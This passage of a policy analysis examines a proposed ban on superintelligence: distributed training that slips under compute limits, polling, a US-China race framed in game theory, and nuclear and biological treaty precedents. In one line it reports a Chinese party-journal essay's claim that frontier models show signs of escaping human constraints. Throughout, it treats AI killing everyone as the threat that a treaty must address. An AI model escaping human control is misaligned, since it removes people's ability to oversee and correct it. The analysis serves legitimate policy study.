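|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ (the estimate for GPT-4) | 101 | $91 million | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

Breaking the treaty's limit this way would be cheap, but reaching the frontier would not be. A small site can hold only a fairly small model, so the developer ends up training it on far more text than it can use efficiently. Going from 101 sites to 4,706 multiplies the cost by more than 40 but the useful result by less than three. The larger figures are also extrapolations. Covenant-72B, the largest published run of this type, used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, less than half the treaty's limit.

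The two years come from a formula for the longest run worth doing:

longest useful run = 1 / (growth in hardware + growth in software + growth in spending)

When hardware, software and spending are growing quickly, a developer who starts later with better equipment will finish before one who started earlier. This limits how long a developer can usefully spend on a single model. At recent growth rates, the limit is about four and a half months. Under a treaty that slowed hardware progress to 6 per cent a year, software progress to 50 per cent and spending growth to 3 per cent, it would be about two years. The more a treaty slowed progress, the longer a cheater could usefully keep working on one model.

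The draft already counts chips that work together as one cluster, wherever they are, so such a project would be illegal, but it would be hard to find. Watching internet traffic would probably fail, because each site needs less than 40 megabits a second, well below the average download speed of an American home. Rahman recommends chip registers, informants and a limit on memory as well as speed. The earlier text, *Article II* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, has no memory limit. The current draft sets one at 1,280 gigabytes, which rules out the hardware in the second and third rows, with 2,304 gigabytes at each site, but not the two sites in the first. The memory limit makes evasion less productive but does not prevent it. The simulation also reached 10²⁵ operations with 23 sites of 16 H100s and a faster connection, for $19 million, though the resulting model was worth only 4.5 × 10²⁴.

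### Models and methods that are already public

By the middle of 2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and had published the parameters of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using the published models. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. It would also just fit in the memory of 16 H100s, the largest set of chips that anyone could keep without registering it under their proposal.

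One proposal is to limit how much people may change a published model. Sixteen H100s would take about 73 days to reach the limit of 10²³ operations, and after that only the law would stop the owner from continuing. This may be acceptable for the models of 2025, but limits on training would not help if somebody published a model already dangerous to run. Under the American bill's ban on possession, the authorities could make websites remove the model and prosecute companies that sold access to it, but they could not search every drive for copies.

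Better algorithms would make hidden projects smaller too. If their efficiency tripled every year, the rate projected in the draft treaty without a research ban, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need 1,000 in about two years and 100 in about four. It would become too small for satellites to detect within the first two years. The MIRI Technical Governance Team later suggested a rate of 60 times a year, at which the fall from 10,000 to 1,000 would take less than seven months. More efficient chips add to the problem. If performance per watt keeps growing by a factor of 1.6 a year, computing that now draws 130 megawatts will draw about 12 in five years.

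### When America tried to control encryption

The export rules that Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger challenged in court generally let companies sell only weak encryption abroad, often with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher broke one of these keys in about eight days using borrowed computers.

People who wanted strong encryption got it despite US export controls. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad online. Customs officials investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. The export rules exempted printed books, so his supporters later printed the program's source code, shipped the pages to Europe and scanned them back into a computer. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products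 from 35 countries outside the United States. The government lifted most of the controls in 2000.

The law did change what large companies sold. Netscape and Microsoft shipped weak encryption to foreign customers for years, and software still supported it long after the rules ended. In 2015 security researchers found that attackers could trick many websites into using it. The controls left ordinary users less safe and did little to hinder anyone determined to evade them.

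Scher and colleagues list the encryption rules among the precedents for restricting AI research, although they say that a precedent shows only that governments can adopt a measure, not that it will work. A ban on publishing algorithms or model parameters would probably have the same result as those rules. It would bind companies with lawyers and shareholders, and so slow the field down, but one leaked file could undo it. Chips are different because they can't be downloaded. A frontier developer who broke the law would still need to buy, house, power and cool thousands of them without anyone noticing.

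## Whether voters and rival states would accept a ban

Few governments will agree to a ban if their voters object or their rivals carry on. Most Americans tell pollsters that they do not want companies to build superintelligence, but far fewer choose a ban when strict rules are also an option. President Trump opposes even a slowdown, mainly because China might get ahead, and British ministers have declined to back Sobel's bill.

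### What pollsters asked

Between 21 and 82 per cent of American voters favour some kind of halt to more powerful AI, depending on the question. Some of the pollsters have a stake in the answer. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, published its own survey in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank, gives the full wording of its questions in *AI Toplines* (2026). *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey by Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, while *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is by Quinnipiac University Poll, which covers many subjects.

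| Pollster | Who answered, and when | What the question put to them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 adults, 29 September to 5 October 2025 | Whether and when anyone should develop superhuman AI | 64% not until proven safe and controllable, or never; 5% as quickly as possible |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, 10–11 June 2026 | Companies "should not build AI systems smarter than humans" until they can demonstrate control | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
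| The same | The same people | Make it illegal for now to build anything more powerful than existing AI, or have no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| The same | The same people | The same ban, or mandatory guardrails | 21% ban, 66% guardrails |
| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams | More than 1,300 likely voters, September 2026 | The Sanders–Casar pause and ban | 68% support |
| Bryson Gillette, in Mousicos | 1,000 registered voters, late September 2026 | Companies building AI that is "smarter than humans at nearly everything" | 58% oppose |
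| Quinnipiac University Poll | Adults, published 30 September 2026 | Four options for the pace of development | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

The three AI Policy Institute results are the most useful, because the same people answered all three questions. Support for an almost identically worded ban fell by 42 points when the alternative changed from no regulation to guardrails. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) concludes that voters were rejecting a lack of rules more than they were asking for a ban.

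That is a reasonable reading, but the question described guardrails that would stop anyone from using AI to make biological weapons and stop AI from "evading human control". A voter who believed that description had little reason to want a ban. MIRI's case for a ban is that nobody knows how to build such a guardrail for a superintelligence, and the question did not mention this. The ban in the question was also broader than a ban on superintelligence, since it covered any AI more powerful than the models of June 2026.

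Other polls that offered a milder option had similar results. Quinnipiac's respondents preferred slowing down to stopping by 47 per cent to 30, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports in its headline that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Data centres are a partial exception, since 38 per cent of voters in an AI Policy Institute poll wanted to ban a local data centre even when the alternative was to require its AI to follow safety rules. That was nearly twice the share who chose a ban over guardrails for more powerful AI. People may object to a data centre's noise and electricity use regardless of the rules its AI follows.

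Wording also affects how frightened people seem. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". Four months earlier, YouGov (2026) had reported that most Americans did not see AI as an existential threat. Both findings can be true, because people often worry about things they think unlikely. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent were more worried about AI agents acting on their own, which is the fear that a ban on superintelligence mainly addresses.

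Americans are also less sure about where the ban should start. In the Future of Life Institute survey, 17 per cent thought that nobody should ever develop "expert-level" AI, a step below superhuman, and another 40 per cent thought that nobody should develop it until it was controllable and safe, making 57 per cent in all. The interviewers described both kinds of AI to people beforehand and asked about benefits as well as risks. This probably made the answers more considered, but it also meant that people had just been thinking about the dangers.

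Most voters still prefer caution when a question mentions China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll of registered voters in which eight in ten wanted careful development and two in ten wanted to move fast to stay ahead of countries like China. In June 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) found that 43 per cent thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Only 12 per cent thought the United States was ahead of China, while 36 per cent thought China was ahead and 33 per cent were unsure. These results do not show whether voters would support stopping alone, because the pollsters cited above did not ask whether the United States should keep a ban that China refuses to join, which is the choice Congress might face.

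Pollsters seem not to have asked about prison. Someone can oppose a company's project without wanting its engineers jailed for 20 years, just as many people want drugs to stay illegal but would not imprison users. Neither supporters nor opponents of criminal penalties can therefore claim that the public agrees with them.

British opinion looks similar, although there are fewer polls. TIME reported that 60 per cent of the roughly 2,300 adults YouGov polled for ControlAI in January 2025 favoured outlawing the development of AI smarter than people.

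### Support across the parties

Many Republican voters agree with Democrats that AI is moving too fast. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, and 64 per cent chose "too fast" while 8 per cent chose "too slow" (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

| Position | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast (Labow) | 76% | 54% |
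| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can demonstrate control (AI Policy Institute) | 84% | 83% |
| A temporary ban is better than no regulation (the same) | 73% | 56% |
| A temporary ban is better than guardrails (the same) | 26% | 18% |

*The AI Safety Majority* calls partisan differences negligible and gives 11 points as the widest gap in the study. This understates the divide, because the gap on the question of a ban or no regulation is 17 points. Republicans and Democrats agree almost completely on the principle but start to disagree when a question mentions making something illegal.

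Public support has not turned into votes in Congress. A bill normally needs 60 of the 100 senators to get past a filibuster, and then the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. Voters also give neither party much reason to act. Labow reports that 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither to do a good job.

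Two possible Democratic candidates for president in 2028 have so far preferred regulation. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI the day before Sanders and Casar published their bill. Governor Gavin Newsom of California had just ordered officials to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies.

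Views on AI do not divide neatly along party lines. Sanders attended a conference on AI alongside Steve Bannon, and Axios notes that both also oppose data centres. Some people on the left are sceptical of talk of extinction, which they think is another form of advertising for the industry and distracts from the harm AI already does to people.

The White House is the largest obstacle in the United States. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage. His position is not popular. In the poll the article describes, 67 per cent of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI. About eight in ten thought keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, while slightly fewer than half thought the same of competing with China.

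In Britain, Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but Labour has not introduced it. More than 125 parliamentarians have joined ControlAI's coalition to press for such a law. They include Labour, Conservative, Green and Liberal Democrat members and Scottish and Welsh nationalists. More than 30 of them sit in the devolved legislatures in Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast, so they cannot vote at Westminster.

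ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which they all signed, asks for less than ControlAI's bill does. It warns that superintelligent systems would "compromise national and global security", but asks only that the government keep its promise of binding regulation, so a signatory could vote against a ban without contradicting the statement. The 70 or so MPs and peers who wrote to the prime minister in September went further by endorsing Sobel's bill itself.

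### Two ways to see the race

Trump's argument about China is easiest to examine with a table from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose the United States and China must each decide whether to stop or race towards superintelligence, without first seeing the other's decision. Each scores 0 if things stay as they are, 10 if it wins and −10 if it loses. If both race, each is equally likely to win, so the gains and losses cancel out on average, but the race itself lowers each country's score by 2. Each cell shows America's score first and China's second.

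| If winning is safe | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America stops | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| America races | 10, −10 | −2, −2 |

AI companies describe a prisoner's dilemma between America and China. If China stops, America gets 10 by racing and 0 by stopping. If China races, America gets −2 by racing and −10 by stopping. Racing is better for America either way, and the same is true for China, so both race and get −2 when they could have had 0. Neither can rely on the other's promise to stop, because each would gain by breaking it.

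Now suppose that a superintelligence kills everyone, including the country that built it, and that this costs each side 100.

| If the winner dies too | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America stops | 0, 0 | −100, −100 |
| America races | −100, −100 | −100, −100 |

With these payoffs, America does better to stop if China stops. If China races, everyone dies whatever America does. Neither country gains by cheating, so an agreement might hold even without inspectors, provided that both governments believed the table's payoffs.

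Most people's beliefs fall somewhere between the two tables. Let *p* be the chance that a superintelligence kills everyone. Racing alone is then worth 10 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p* to America, which is positive only if *p* is below about 9 per cent. Above that, America would prefer to stop if it knew that China would stop too. But if China races, America does better by racing at any *p* below 100 per cent, because if it survives, it would rather have an even chance of winning than a certain defeat.

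So trust matters as well as risk. With these scores, stopping pays if the chance that the other side also stops is greater than

8 × (1 − *p*) / (102 × *p* − 2)

| Chance that superintelligence kills everyone | How confident a country must be that its rival will stop |
|---|---|
| 2% (the top of Nora Belrose's range for catastrophe) | No level of confidence is enough |
| 10% | 88% |
| 25% (Dario Amodei's chance of things going "really, really badly") | 26% |
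| 90% (MIRI's research leaders go higher) | 1% |

This is why people who agree about China's character can disagree about a treaty. Belrose expects both countries would race even if they trusted each other completely, while MIRI's leaders would risk a treaty even with very little trust. Inspections can make a government more confident that its rival has stopped, but they give it no reason to believe that superintelligence is dangerous.

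The scores are illustrative, and a leader who cared more about victory would choose different ones. If winning scored 50 and losing scored minus 50, racing alone would be worthwhile at any risk below 33 per cent, so a government could accept Amodei's figure and race anyway. Haste, however, could make stopping the better choice. Suppose one country racing alone has a 30 per cent chance of killing everyone, but two countries cutting corners to beat each other have a 40 per cent chance. With the original scores, America would then do better to stop even if China did not. Leahy and Alfour's advice that each country should ban superintelligence at once, without waiting for the others, makes sense under assumptions like these.

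The leader and the follower also have different interests. If America had an 80 per cent chance of winning a race in which winning was safe, it would score 4 on average when both countries raced, and China would score −8. America would then prefer the race to an agreement, while China would much prefer the agreement. America would prefer the agreement only if *p* rose above about 4 per cent. On this reasoning, China might be easier to persuade than America.

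Both governments also have to see the danger. If American leaders think winning is safe, America will race even if Chinese leaders think winning is fatal, and everyone will remain at risk. Trump said at the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence wins, which fits the first table. Des Browne warned that nobody would control what they had won, which fits the second.

### What China has said

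Chinese statements about the danger became stronger in November 2026, when Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion (very rapid recursive self-improvement) could threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post from that month, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

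China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*, a report by the Chinese news site ifeng.

Neither statement commits China to stop anything. An essay in a party journal can show which worries officials can voice in public, but does not bind the government. Safety standards govern how companies build AI, so they are closer to Amodei's approach than to Yudkowsky's. A commitment that mattered to a treaty would limit the size of training runs or allow foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres.

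Earlier Chinese policy has the same two sides. China signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which 28 countries and the European Union recognised that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. In July 2025 it proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. A month later it published a plan, "AI Plus", to spread AI through most of the economy by 2030. These policies are consistent, since a country can want a great deal of ordinary AI and no superintelligence, but they don't show what China would do if the two became hard to tell apart.

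A suspicious American official could say that Chinese warnings are easy to make and might encourage the United States to slow down alone. A Chinese official could say the same about the American executives who call for a slower pace while their president promises to win. Either government could make its words more believable by making a concession first, for example by opening one large data centre to the other's inspectors. The Sanders–Casar bill would at least direct the United States to seek international agreements that prevent anyone from developing superintelligence anywhere, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

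### What the nuclear treaty achieved

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that the number of nuclear powers might grow from four to ten by 1970 and to 15 or 20 by 1975. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. By 1975 six countries had tested a nuclear device and Israel had probably built one without a test. Nine states have nuclear weapons today. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

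In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky draws hope from this record. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on much of it despite hating each other, because the leaders of both countries expected to fare badly themselves in a nuclear war. Their views of nuclear war were something like the one in the second table, even though they disagreed about nearly everything else.

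The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was only part of the reason more countries did not build nuclear weapons. American protection made it easier for West Germany and Japan to do without their own bombs, and American pressure stopped programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. The treaty also failed to stop some countries from seeking or building the bomb. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed. Iraq signed, accepted inspections and ran a secret weapons programme that inspectors uncovered only after it lost the Gulf War in 1991. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and tested a bomb three years later.

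The slow spread of nuclear weapons may be tolerable because countries that have them can still deter each other. Violations of a ban on superintelligence would not be tolerable if a single one could kill everyone. Kennedy's forecast was too high by more than half, but even a few violations of an AI treaty would mean it had failed by Yudkowsky's standard.

The two bargains also differ in whom they restrain. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five countries that had already tested bombs keep them, in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament and share civilian nuclear technology. Most members gave up weapons they did not have and might never have built. A ban on superintelligence would require the largest sacrifice from the two countries closest to building it.

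The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is a better match in that respect. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to build almost no defences against each other's missiles, because each feared that such defences would tempt the other side to strike first. Both were leaders in the technology and gave up systems they were about to build. They checked each other's compliance by satellite. In 1983 the Americans spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the rules, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the violation and took it down. The treaty worked because the forbidden equipment was huge and both sides thought they were safer without it. It lasted 30 years, until the United States changed its mind and withdrew in 2002 to build missile defences.

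### What went wrong with the biological treaty

The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, bans a whole class of weapons for everyone, as a ban on superintelligence would do for a class of AI. It is also the clearest example of the danger of a treaty without inspectors, because the Soviet Union helped write it and then built up the secret biological weapons programme that Vladimir Pasechnik exposed.

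In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people downwind. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected the truth but could not prove it, and a formal complaint would have gone to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.

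The Soviet leaders evidently thought that secret biological weapons would be useful, so their incentives resembled those in the first table. Mistrust helped them justify the weapons programme. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, but Ken Alibek, one of the Soviet programme's managers, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had assumed the Americans were lying. He changed his mind in 1991, when he toured American sites and found no sign of a programme. Earlier visits might not have changed his superiors' policy, but they would have removed one of their excuses for it.

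Countries spent much of the 1990s negotiating a system of inspections for the biological weapons treaty. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of its defence laboratories and drug companies. AI companies and armies would raise the same objections to foreign inspectors in their data centres. An AI treaty that covered only large training runs could work better, because those are much easier to detect than a fermenter full of anthrax. If better algorithms made dangerous projects small enough to hide, the biological treaty would become the closer precedent.

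### Destroying an illegal data centre

A treaty does not bind countries that refuse to sign it, and a country that breaks it may ignore sanctions. Yudkowsky argues that states must be ready to destroy an illegal data centre from the air. In TIME in 2023, he added that nuclear-armed allies should be willing to run some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. Critics have often quoted him as wanting to bomb or even "nuke" data centres. He replies that he was writing about a rogue data centre that defied a working ban, that a conventional missile would be enough, and that he regards the taboo on first use of nuclear weapons as one of the great achievements since 1945.

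One objection is that enforcing a ban could lead to escalation. Yudkowsky discusses the hardest case, in which North Korea, which has about 50 nuclear weapons, steals enough chips to build an unmonitored data centre. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* recommends telling North Korea's government plainly that it is terrifying the United States and China, and that they will destroy the site with conventional weapons unless it shuts down. Yudkowsky does not expect North Korea to respond with nuclear weapons, because its leaders know how that would end for them. But he would take that risk rather than let one country's threats break an arrangement that protects everybody.

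Yudkowsky also argues that plain warnings make a war less likely, because a government that knows exactly what will provoke an attack can avoid doing it. He cites one view of 1939, that Hitler read Britain's polite messages about Poland himself, without his diplomats to interpret them, and took the politeness for weakness. Yudkowsky thinks Saddam Hussein made a similar mistake about Kuwait in 1990.

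Rough arithmetic shows that whether a strike on a data centre would save lives on average depends heavily on the estimate of AI risk. A strike that was certain to start a war with North Korea, killing 20 million people, would still do so if it removed more than about a 0.24 per cent chance of AI killing all 8.25 billion people. A strike on a great power would have to remove a larger risk. Xia and colleagues estimated in the journal *Nature Food* in 2022 that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through hunger. If a strike had a one in ten chance of starting a war on that scale, it would have to remove a risk of more than 6 per cent. MIRI's leaders might accept that, but someone who shares Belrose's estimate would not, and would regard the enforcers as a greater danger than the data centre.

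The calculation also depends on the attackers being right about what is in the building. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq to remove weapons of mass destruction that Iraq no longer had. A mistake would be easier to make with data centres, because one that trains an illegal model looks much like one that streams films.

Governments have bombed suspicious sites before, with mixed results. Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria did not retaliate. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) found that Israel's destruction of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 pushed Iraq to start a secret weapons programme, although it also forced Iraqi scientists to take a slower technical route. A country that lost a data centre might likewise scatter its remaining chips among smaller sites.

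In 1994 the United States planned a strike on North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon but negotiated instead, partly because North Korean artillery could have killed huge numbers of people in Seoul. North Korea had at most one or two nuclear bombs at the time. Yudkowsky could answer that American leaders did not expect the reactor to kill their own children, and that they would act differently if they did. That may be so, but the threat would work only if other governments believed this in advance.

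The threat of force is also weakest against the United States and China, where it would matter most because they have most of the world's AI chips. Neither could bomb the other's data centres without risking a major war. Force might keep smaller countries from breaking an agreement between the two, but it could not make either of them sign one or stay in it.
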